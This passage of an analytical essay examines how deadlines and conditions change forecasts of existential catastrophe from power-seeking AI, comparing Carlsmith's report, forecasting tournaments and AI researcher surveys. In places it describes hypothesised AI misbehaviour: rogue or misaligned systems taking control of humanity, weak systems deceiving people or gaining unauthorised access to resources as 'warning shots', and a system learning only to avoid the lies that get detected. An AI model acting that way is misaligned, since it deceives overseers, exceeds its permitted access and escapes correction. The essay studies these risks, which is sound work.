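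His 10% also shows how much the choice of event matters. Nine of the ten percentage points are for outcomes where a rogue AI is in control but people are still alive, and one is for outcomes where it has killed everyone. A reader asked whether the AI in the first group would eventually kill everyone too, but take decades to do it. If so, the estimate by 2100 would be 1% when the catastrophe is dated to extinction and 10% when it is dated to loss of control.

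The four kinds of question allow very different amounts of time after arrival.

| Question, given arrival by 2070 | Time allowed if arrival is in 2030 | Time allowed if arrival is in 2069 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2070 (Carlsmith) | 40 years | 1 year |
| Catastrophe by 2200 (Good Judgment) | 170 years | 131 years |
| Catastrophe within 100 years (Wildeford) | 100 years | 100 years |
| Catastrophe at any time (Future Fund) | No limit | No limit |

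In the notation used earlier, each answer is an average of q(a, s) over arrivals up to 2070. The questions differ only in s, the number of years allowed after arrival, which is 2070 − a for Carlsmith, 2200 − a for Good Judgment, 100 for Wildeford and infinity for the Future Fund.

Carlsmith's question can measure the probability of a catastrophe by 2070, but it can't distinguish safe systems from those that haven't had time to do harm. A deadline of 2200 allows for most delays between a system's arrival and the harm it causes, even if the system arrives just before 2070, so the answer is closer to the total risk in worlds where AGI arrives by 2070. Removing the deadline measures that total, but then nobody can ever score a forecast that no catastrophe will happen.

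Wildeford's version is the best of the four for comparing early systems with late ones, because each system gets the same amount of time to cause a catastrophe. If someone gave a 28% chance of catastrophe for systems arriving in the 2030s and 15% for those arriving in the 2060s, the difference would have to come from how dangerous the systems are and how quickly they act. The requirement that the catastrophe be attributable to the system excludes harm from unrelated later systems, though it might be hard to apply if the first system had designed its successors.

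A single 100-year figure doesn't show how long the lag is between a system's arrival and a catastrophe. To estimate that, a forecaster could give the risk within 10 years of arrival and the risk within 100 years, for the same system and the same outcome. If the answers were 6% and 9%, the three-point difference would be the probability of a catastrophe that takes more than a decade. People could also check the 10-year forecast much sooner.

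However, they would need to agree on when the ten years began. Arrival in Carlsmith's sense could come years before anyone builds a system, and people might recognise a minimal menace only after it had acted. A calendar date avoids that problem. However they set the period, all four questions exclude catastrophes from systems that first become possible in 2080.

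## Whether a cutoff counts later risk as zero

An estimate of the risk by a certain date leaves the later risk open. Someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 could consistently think that the following century will be very safe or very dangerous. But using that 5% as the whole risk from power-seeking AI assumes that the risk after 2070 is zero or small enough to ignore.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that the risk after 2070 is zero. He expects a later cutoff to raise his estimate, which it couldn't do if the years after 2070 were safe. But a reader could easily misread the reversed argument in his appendix. It ends with a probability of about 95% that "we'll avoid catastrophe", and the words "Before 2070" appear at the top of the list of premises, not beside that result.

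The first item on that list, to which he gives 35%, is that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. So in more than a third of the 95%, people reach 2070 without having faced the danger. In the constant-rate illustration with no lag, futures that make up 2.8 of those 35 percentage points later end in catastrophe.

### How readers lose the date

Carlsmith first shared the report in a forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, and some comments there compare estimates without their dates. One commenter summed up the discussion by grouping Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours, a 2008 survey and a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky at "about a 3% estimate of AI risk", compared with about 30% among AI safety researchers.

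These numbers cover different periods and outcomes. Carlsmith's period ends in 2070 and the survey's in 2100. The 80,000 Hours figure, from 2017, was for a severe catastrophe within 100 years. The figure another commenter quoted from Karnofsky was the chance that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years, which isn't a risk of catastrophe. Dropping the cutoff raises Carlsmith's estimate by only about half in the illustration, so dates can't explain most of a tenfold gap. But a reader of that summary couldn't tell that the dates explain any of it.

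Carlsmith distinguished between time horizons in his own replies. When he restated a claim about what safety researchers believe, he added that it covered a catastrophe "at some point, not necessarily before 2070". When he listed other people's estimates, he gave the target date for each or noted that there was none.

Another commenter kept the date but objected that 5% implies 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which seemed to him far too much. But 35 of those 95 percentage points come from Carlsmith's doubt that the systems will arrive in time, which has nothing to do with safety. Given arrival, his confidence that there will be no catastrophe by 2070 is about 92%. The commenter, without setting a date, gave a more than 95% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if systems able to match top scientists arrive while AI is still as hard to understand as it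 was in 2020. So Carlsmith and the commenter disagree mainly about the danger, and comparing their figures for 2070 would hide much of that disagreement.

A third commenter warned that defining a risk narrowly can give readers a false sense of security, and suggested that anyone who estimates a specific risk should also estimate the broader one. He was referring to definitions that put some AI disasters in another category, but a cutoff date can mislead readers in the same way. Adding an estimate that includes later years would address this.

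### Why 2071 matters as much as 2069

Losing the date matters most when people use the number to judge how much is at stake. The objection to using a dated estimate for this has three premises:

1. What makes an existential catastrophe so bad is that humanity loses its future.
2. A catastrophe in 2071 destroys almost as much of that future as one in 2069.
3. There is a real chance that the catastrophe happens, and that it happens after 2070.

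If all three are true, someone who measures the stakes by the risk up to 2070 leaves out part of what matters to them.

Premise one is an ethical claim that some people reject. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has good reason to worry more about a catastrophe in 2040 than one in 2090, because most of today's adults will have died of other causes by 2090. But Carlsmith can't easily reject the premise, since he defines an existential catastrophe by how much it reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.

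Premise two is hard to deny for anyone who accepts premise one. Using the risk by 2070 as a measure of the stakes amounts to giving a catastrophe full weight until the end of 2070 and no weight from the next day. People who think later harms matter less don't usually discount them all at once. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a catastrophe in 2071 has 98% of the weight of one in 2069. Someone who cares only about people now alive should also reduce the weight gradually, as fewer of those people remain.

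Whether premise three holds depends on timelines and lag. In the constant-rate illustration, more than a third of the eventual risk comes after 2070. But a forecaster who has short timelines and expects no lag can reject the premise, and makes only a small error by treating the risk by 2070 as the total.

### Reasons to stop at 2070 anyway

Forecasts get gradually less reliable the further ahead they reach. That may be a reason to stop somewhere, but it doesn't single out 2070, since nobody can foresee 2069 much better than 2071. Uncertainty about the later years is also a reason to give a wide range for their risk, and zero is the bottom of that range. If systems that arrive after 2070 could be anything from perfectly safe to twice as dangerous as earlier ones, the later risk in the illustration is anywhere from 0 to 5.5 percentage points.

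Carlsmith similarly doesn't think the difficulty of forecasting timelines justifies assuming, openly or tacitly, that APS systems are very unlikely by 2070. He also observes that people who try to influence the future are betting on how it will go, even if they never write down a forecast. On this view, anyone who ignores the years after 2070 is betting that those years will be safe.

A better defence is that people living after 2070 can deal with their own risks. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people today may be able to reduce risk in their own century and perhaps in nearby ones, but can do much less about risk a thousand centuries away. He wants estimates of what an action achieves to focus on the periods it can affect.

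This is a good reason to spend most of one's effort on near risks. It doesn't make the later risks zero, because a forecast of the risk after 2070 should already allow for whatever people will do about it then. It also doesn't support 2070 in particular as the cutoff, since Thorstad's near periods are whole centuries. And it doesn't help us judge a policy that moves risk from one period to another. For example, a government that postpones a dangerous technology until 2071 affects the risk in 2071.

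Some other catastrophe might destroy civilisation before AI could. Thorstad calls this background risk and criticises models that ignore it. Including it reduces the later risk from AI only slightly. If catastrophes unrelated to AI had a 20% chance of happening each century, a deliberately high figure, their hazard would be about 0.22% a year, compared with about 2.1% a year for the arrival of APS systems in the illustration. If neither has happened by 2070, the chance that APS systems come first is 2.1 divided by the sum of the two hazards, or about 91%. The risk from late arrivals would then fall from 2.8 percentage points to 2.5.

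Other catastrophes would halve that risk only if they were as likely as arrival in any given year, which means an 88% chance of one per century. A world destroyed by something else first isn't safe either, so this defence gives little reassurance to anyone who cares about humanity's future as a whole.

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and his readers, or their children, could expect to see the claims tested. He concedes that he hasn't worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, although he thinks the overall claim, permanent disempowerment by 2070, is less ambiguous. Even a clear result would reveal little about whether an estimate as low as 5% was right. Suppose one forecaster gives 5%, another gives 1%, and an onlooker thinks each is equally likely to be right. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, the onlooker's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from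 50% to 49%.

The test would work better on high estimates. If the date passed without a catastrophe, an onlooker evenly split between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% would end up about 80% confident in Carlsmith's estimate. The 65% estimate for arrival is also much easier to test than the 5% for catastrophe. So testability is a fair reason to publish a dated estimate, but a forecaster can publish an undated one beside it without making the dated one less testable.

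### Lifland's safe state

Eli Lifland's review of the report raised an objection that bears on the cutoff, although it wasn't about the date. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, where players often look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. He thought people should ask how likely humanity is to reach such a position with AI, not only how likely it is to avoid a disaster.

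The position he had in mind is a world with aligned APS systems and essentially no chance that someone creates misaligned ones and ruins everything. Intermediate positions might also be useful. In one of his examples, the major developers agree to slow down, trusted weaker AI systems watch for dangerous APS systems, and researchers use the time to do a great deal of alignment work.

Lifland accepted that Carlsmith's decomposition of the problem is technically fine but thought it leads people to give low estimates. Someone working through the six premises tends to picture a particular system, or set of systems, and ask whether it would take over. But humanity is safe only if no developer deploys a system that would. If that is very hard to achieve, very high probabilities for some premises may be correct, but people hesitate to give them because such numbers seem overconfident.

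Carlsmith replied that asking about a nearly ideal outcome is too broad, because a forecaster would have to estimate the chances that people misuse aligned AI, that the future is mediocre without any obvious catastrophe, and that some disaster unrelated to AI happens first. But he agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state where nobody deploys APS systems that disempower it, and that the report could perhaps say more about this.

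Lifland agreed that disasters unrelated to AI were outside the project. But he argued that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states of the world are stable enough to prevent them, and that this is a different question from which states are ideal. He seems right. Carlsmith's reply answers the broad version of the question but not the narrower one.

The cutoff makes the narrower question more important, because avoiding a catastrophe by 2070 and being safe in 2070 can be very different. Carlsmith's 2021 credences divide the possibilities like this:

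| Situation at the end of 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe has happened | 5.1% |
| APS systems have arrived and there has been no catastrophe | 59.9% |
| APS systems have not arrived | 35% |

Most of Lifland's safe state would fall in the middle row, but that row also includes worlds with misaligned systems that haven't yet acted, or with careless developers who haven't yet built one. The illustration without a lag treats all of the 59.9% as permanently safe, a convenient assumption that nobody has defended. The bottom row contains hardly any safe states, unless a ban has become permanent. The probability of the safe state can't be derived from Carlsmith's numbers, so a forecaster would need to estimate it separately to answer Lifland's question.

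### Comparing delays, bans and safety work

The difference between risk by the date and eventual risk matters when people compare policies. Suppose a policy leaves the systems just as dangerous but delays their arrival by ten years, so the constant yearly chance of arrival starts in 2031 instead of 2021. The table compares this delay with a ban until 2071 and a safety programme that makes every system a tenth less dangerous. As before, any catastrophe happens as soon as the systems arrive.

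| Policy | Risk by 2070 | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Ten-year delay | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| Safety programme | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| Ban until 2071 | 0% | 7.9% |

Someone who looks only at the risk by 2070 would choose the ban, and would slightly prefer the delay to the safety programme. But only the safety programme reduces the eventual risk, so someone concerned with that would choose it instead. Under the ban, the risk by 2070 would be zero even if chips became so cheap in the meantime that the systems had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe once they were built. The eventual risk would then be 20%, two and a half times what it would have been without the ban.

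People with short timelines can make the same mistake with a nearer date. If we treat Halstead's milestone as premise one, his forecast gives an 80% chance of arrival by January 2035. Multiplying this by Carlsmith's 7.9% gives a 6.3% risk by then. Delaying his whole forecast by ten years reduces that figure to zero, because it then gives no chance of arrival before the cutoff.

Delaying a catastrophe by ten years has value even if the eventual risk stays the same. Billions of people get ten more years of ordinary life, and those who die of other causes in that time never face the catastrophe. The risk by 2070 captures some of this benefit, so it is somewhat useful to someone who cares about people alive today, but it is a poor measure of the risk to humanity's long-term future.

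A delay reduces the eventual risk if people use the time to make the systems safer. If ten years of work makes every later system a quarter less dangerous, the eventual risk falls from 7.9% to 5.9%. A delay also helps if it sometimes becomes permanent, for instance because a temporary ban leads to an agreement never to build such systems. It lowers the risk overall only if these gains outweigh any added danger from cheaper hardware or a faster takeoff.

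The timing of the delay also matters. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", in which fairly weak AI systems try to deceive people or gain unauthorised access to resources, and people catch them. He would prefer these to come early, when the systems are easier to control and there is more time to learn from them. On this reasoning, ten extra years between the first warning shots and the really dangerous systems should do more good than ten extra years before any warning shots.

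But people could waste the time. Carlsmith notes that penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that get detected, so the problem looks solved when it isn't. Some developers may also press ahead because they think the risk is low or the profits are worth it. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, it began to get attention at the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. More than a century of notice hadn't stopped the problem from getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He admits that AI differs in many ways, such as how quickly and directly it might do harm.

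### What reaching 2070 is worth

Treating the years after 2070 as safe understates the total risk and exaggerates the benefit of surviving to 2070. If humanity avoids an AI catastrophe in 2060 and then suffers one in 2090, it has gained thirty years rather than its whole future. The value of surviving to 2070 therefore depends on how much risk remains afterwards.

Thorstad distinguishes the risk in a single period, such as a century, from the cumulative risk over many periods. If every century has the same risk r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. At 20% a century, this comes to 67% over five centuries and 89% over ten. At 0.1% a century, it is 1% over ten centuries but 63% over a thousand. So it isn't enough to describe Lifland's safe state as one where catastrophe is "very unlikely", because a risk that is tiny in each century can still be large over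 the whole time the state is supposed to last.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates the value of reducing risk in the present century alone. He begins with a simple model from Toby Ord in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of catastrophe, and every catastrophe causes extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and of nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

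If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of the century, v, and then faces the same future again, worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. Multiplying that by v/r gives f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A higher risk gives the policy more to remove, but it also shortens the future humanity can expect afterwards.

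This result conflicts with the common view that preventing an existential catastrophe now is far more valuable than almost anything else. Thorstad argues that the best way to defend that view is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The table gives his figures for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life. He assumes the risk is 20% a century until the dangerous period ends.

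| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing this century's risk is extremely valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. The first person should try hard to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

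A policy's value also depends on how long its effect lasts. Thorstad's example is a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated that it could save a year of life for as little as 12.5 cents. That cost rises to $50 if total existential risk is 20% a century, and to $250 if the programme also works only in the present century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the same family of models to let the risk change over time and to vary how long an action's effects last. An alignment method that keeps working for every later generation of AI systems would be worth far more than one that works only for the first, even if both had the same effect on the risk by 2070.

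Thorstad doubts that the evidence for the time of perils hypothesis is good. People who think the risk is high now usually blame new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful, so they need to explain why the risk would fall. Ord and Carl Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and argues that a more specific kind of progress, greater unity between nations, wouldn't be enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people united with all the others, its government would care about only twenty times as many people, and he thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

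Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report, offers an economic reason. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they should put more of their resources into safety. In his model, the risk is proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and ε and β control how strongly each affects the risk. If both outputs double, the risk is multiplied by 2^(ε − β), so it halves if ε is 1 and β is 2, and doubles if ε is 2 and β is 1.

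A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post of Thorstad's argument, suspects that the model's conclusions depend mainly on safety research reducing risk quickly, but hadn't checked this. If so, the model supports the earlier point that waiting lowers the risk only if safety work continues.

Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for the hypothesis but gives several reasons for doubt. The risk from AI comes mainly from better technology rather than higher consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a device for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. And Aschenbrenner's model assumes societies spend the right amount on safety, whereas each country would rather leave the expense to others.

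He sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. He says the questions it raises are too difficult for one paper. This leaves out the version of the hypothesis that matters most here. If McAleese is right that an aligned superintelligence could prevent further catastrophes, a world that has one by 2070 has already been through most of its risk, while a world with no APS systems by then still faces all of the danger from AI. Carlsmith's 95% includes both kinds of world.

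## What forecasters say for other horizons

Good Judgment's questions about 2070 and 2200 differed in more than their dates. Measuring the effect of the date alone requires asking the same people how likely the same event is by each of several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and Hadshar and the institute wrote up the AI results.

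### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity such as nuclear war and AI. They worked in teams through four stages, revising their own forecasts as they discussed each other's arguments. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

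The tournament had two AI questions. One was about catastrophe, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of all humans within five years. The other was about extinction, defined as AI killing everyone or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Neither definition matches Carlsmith's existential catastrophe, which includes AI taking permanent control even if everyone lives. The tournament's definition of catastrophe also covers some events he wouldn't count, such as an AI-made disease that kills a billion people but from which civilisation recovers.

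These are the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' estimate of catastrophe is 0.01% for 2030 and 2.13% for 2100, which is over 200 times higher. Someone could make AI sound harmless or worrying by choosing which figure to quote, while still reporting the same people's views accurately.

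The choice of date also changes how much the two groups seem to disagree. The experts' estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, but the gap in percentage points grows from 0.02 to 2.6. Much of the disagreement about 2030 may be about whether anyone will have built dangerous AI by then. A later date leaves more time for that, so the remaining disagreement has more to do with the danger itself.

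About two thirds of the catastrophe risk that the superforecasters estimate up to 2100 falls after 2050, as does over 90% of the extinction risk. Several teams argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard, because an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. If these teams are right, extinction would require either much more powerful systems or much more time than a catastrophe would.

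The dates also affected how the institute could reward forecasters for accuracy. It can soon check forecasts for 2030 against events, but 2100 is too far away for that. For the later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the other forecasters will say and score better the closer they get. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. That might mean that better forecasters worry less, but the group had only five people, and skill at predicting other forecasters' answers may not carry over to predicting events as far off as 2100.

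### Assuming that AGI arrives

After the tournament, the institute asked participants about the risk of extinction if AGI exists by 2070. It also asked about transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows at least 15% beyond its previous peak. Only some participants answered, so the first row below gives the tournament forecasts of those who did.

| Extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
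|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption about AI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadruples if we assume either kind of AI arrives. We would expect some increase, because they gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. Multiplying that chance by the 1% conditional risk gives 0.13 percentage points, a little over half of their overall estimate of 0.225%. The rest would have to come from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100, or from AI that falls short of AGI.

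But the size of the increase depends on how people read the question. In the tournament, forecasters gave the chance that AI would cause extinction. The later survey asked for the chance of human extinction, assuming AGI, and didn't name a cause. The tournament's superforecasters had put extinction from all causes at 1% by 2100, so someone who took the later question literally could have answered 1% without thinking that AGI made any difference.

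The same ambiguity affects the longer-term figures. The superforecasters' estimate triples when the deadline moves from 2100 to 2200, while the experts' estimate given AGI rises only from 6% to 7%. This could mean that the experts expect any harm from AGI to come fairly soon and the superforecasters expect a long delay. Or the superforecasters may only be including the risk of pandemics and nuclear wars over another hundred years.

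### The same event in 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts a very similar question about catastrophe. This is the same panel that gave an 80% chance that AGI would be recognized before 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts also gave forecasts for two scenarios for 2030, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table adds the experts' forecasts without a scenario and the forecasts of four leading AI models, both from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

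| Chance that AI kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2026 panel gives a much lower risk estimate for 2100 than the tournament's AI experts did. The groups are made up of different people, so this doesn't show that experts have changed their minds. Their estimates for 2030 are nearly the same, but the tournament's experts were forecasting eight years ahead and the panel only four and a half, so the panel's estimate per year is about one and a half times as high.

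The institute summarises the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is correct for the 2050 and 2100 horizons, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

The rapid scenario also provides the comparison that the Good Judgment study lacked. The same people assumed that very capable AI would arrive by 2030 and estimated the risk of the same event by three dates. Their median estimate was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so half the risk this century falls more than twenty years after the systems arrive. If catastrophe tended to follow arrival quickly, the estimates would rise soon after 2030 and then level off. The yearly risk does decline, but only from about 0.2 percentage points between 2030 and 2050 to about 0.1 points after that.

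This is some evidence against assuming no lag, though I wouldn't put much weight on the exact shape.

The deaths could come from later systems or from people misusing AI, which Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover. The figures 1%, 5% and 10% are also the kind of round numbers people choose when they see three dates in a row.

The AI models' forecasts are also higher for later dates. Their median is 0.01% for the next twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, which is 47 times as much risk for a period about four times as long. Their estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

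No one will be able to score these forecasts for 2100 in time for the results to be useful. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happened. Harford notes that waiting is not a fully satisfactory method when the event is human extinction.

Forecasters can instead look for earlier and smaller events. The 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035, or unconditional chances of about 16% and 31%. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eleven people worried about AI and eleven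 sceptics looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

### AI researchers with and without a deadline

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, and its question about extinction usually has no deadline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. In answer to one version of the question, 1,321 respondents estimated how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those from the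 audience at a Harvard debate.

Other respondents saw a version of the question with a 100-year limit, and their median answer was also 5%. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports both medians but calls them means.

Two explanations are at least as good as the idea that the researchers ignored the deadline. The first is that a hundred years is long enough to include most of the risk for anyone who expects capable AI this century. With the constant yearly chance of arrival used in the earlier illustration, and no lag, about 88% of the eventual risk falls within a hundred years, so an eventual risk of 5% would mean 4.4% in that period. The second is that people who give probabilities off the top of their heads rarely give a figure as exact as 4.4%. They would probably round it to 5%, so a small real difference wouldn't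 show up in the median.

Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that the form of a question can matter more than its deadline. Researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post of the results, gives a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for "extremely bad" effects such as extinction. Respondents were told to assume that such machines exist, which should raise their estimates, and the worst category seems broad enough to include permanent disempowerment. Yet the mean is 7 points lower than for the question without that assumption. Respondents probably assigned less to the worst outcome because they also had to assign probabilities to four others.

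AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the response rate was about 10% and the analysis included 1,580 researchers. The median for the undated question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. This fits the idea that the median jumps between round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can look like a doubling.

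The researchers' timelines had also shortened. Their median date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042. That alone can't explain much of the increase, since a risk estimate with no deadline stays the same unless people think that systems arriving sooner are more dangerous or that their arrival has become more certain.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% from 241 language models asked the undated question. The paper cautions that the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published expert polls. The models' agreement with the researchers is therefore not independent support for 10%.

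### When people ignore the length of the period

People often give nearly the same probability for a short period and a long one, which is called insensitivity to time frame. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a test of this in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). One group of forecasters estimated the chance that Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's government would fall within three months, and a separate group estimated the chance within six. The researchers ran the experiment with both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters.

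| | Within three months | Within six months | Six months at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The last column, which was not part of the experiment, shows what the six-month answer would be if the danger to Assad were the same in each half. If the chance of falling in three months is 40%, the chance of surviving six is 60% × 60%, or 36%, so the chance of falling is 64%. The ordinary forecasters' 41% makes sense only if nearly all the danger lay in the first three months, and there was no obvious reason to think so. The superforecasters' answers were close to those a constant rate would give.

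Each ordinary forecaster saw only one deadline, so none of them contradicted themselves. They seem to have answered a vaguer question, such as how shaky Assad's position was, and then applied their answer to the deadline they were given. Someone asked about AI risk by 2070 could likewise decide how frightening AI is and give a probability that would have been much the same for 2050 or 2150.

The form gave Carlsmith's reviewers only one date, so they might have given the same estimates for a different one. If a reviewer would have written 5% for any date this century, it makes little sense to convert that 5% into an estimate for 2100 with a formula that assumes the reviewer thought about when the systems would arrive. Asking for a separate credence for premise one helps, because it makes reviewers consider the date at least once.

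The tournament is less exposed to the problem, because participants forecast all three dates and a superforecaster who gave the same answer each time would notice. But seeing the dates together may also make the answers differ more. People know that a later date should get a higher estimate, so they may raise theirs without a clear idea of how much higher it should be. To test this, the institute would have to ask a separate group about each date, as in the Assad experiment.

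Journalists can change a forecast's time horizon when they report it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but the summary at the top changes the period to "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to a little over four. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over ten years implies only about 4% by the end of 2030.

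### Converting one kind of estimate into another

Comparisons of Samotsvety's forecasts can mislead if they leave out a condition. In 2022, eleven of the group's forecasters gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe comes before APS systems. They also gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, assuming that someone develops AGI by 2070. The second forecast covers any existential catastrophe from AI, not only takeover, and sets no deadline for the catastrophe.

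A newsletter divided a 25% forecast for takeover by a 38% forecast for total risk from AI and concluded that takeover makes up about two thirds of the risk. Eli Lifland, who had collected the forecasts, commented that this calculation doesn't work because the 38% is conditional on AGI being developed, while the 25% includes the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100. The newsletter's writer agreed and promised a correction.

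Lifland started with Samotsvety's 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100. He divided the 25% risk of takeover by 81% to get a 31% risk of takeover if transformative AI arrives. That is about 82% of the 38% total risk.

That comparison is much better, but the periods still don't match. The 31% covers arrivals up to 2100 and includes takeovers only up to the same year, while the 38% covers arrivals up to 2070 and has no cutoff date for outcomes. If the dates matched, takeover's share would probably be higher than 82%, at least if later arrivals are no more dangerous than earlier ones.

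One can also convert in the other direction, turning the 38% into a figure that doesn't assume AGI. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, it is about 52% by 2070. Multiplying 52% by 38% gives about 20%. The 38% was the larger of the two original estimates, but after conversion it is the smaller, even though it covers more kinds of catastrophe. This is because it leaves out any catastrophe caused by AGI that arrives after 2070.

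The Future Fund's 15% also has to be multiplied by the chance of AGI by 2070. If the chance of AGI rises evenly from the fund's 20% by 2043 to its 60% by 2100, it reaches 39% by 2070, and 39% of 15% is 5.8%, the figure that Hadshar lists. The even rise is only a guess, but the result is similar if the yearly chance of AGI stays constant after 2043. The chance by 2070 is then 42%, and the result is 6.4%.

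Hadshar's table labels the 5.8% with the year 2070 and lists it next to Carlsmith's 5% for 2070. But the fund's 2070 is a deadline for AGI, not for the catastrophe. If catastrophe comes ten years after AGI, only AGI by 2060 counts toward the risk by 2070. The chance of AGI by 2060 is about 32%, which lowers the risk by 2070 to 4.8%.

The same table compares the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe with about 14% for Carlsmith, the product of his probabilities for the first four premises. This is a worse match, because premise four requires a trillion dollars of damage, which needn't kill anyone, while the tournament's question requires the deaths of more than 10% of humanity.

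### Which estimates can be compared

The table below lists the main estimates, using the one for 2100 where a group gave estimates for several dates. "Mass death" refers to what the tournament called a catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period.

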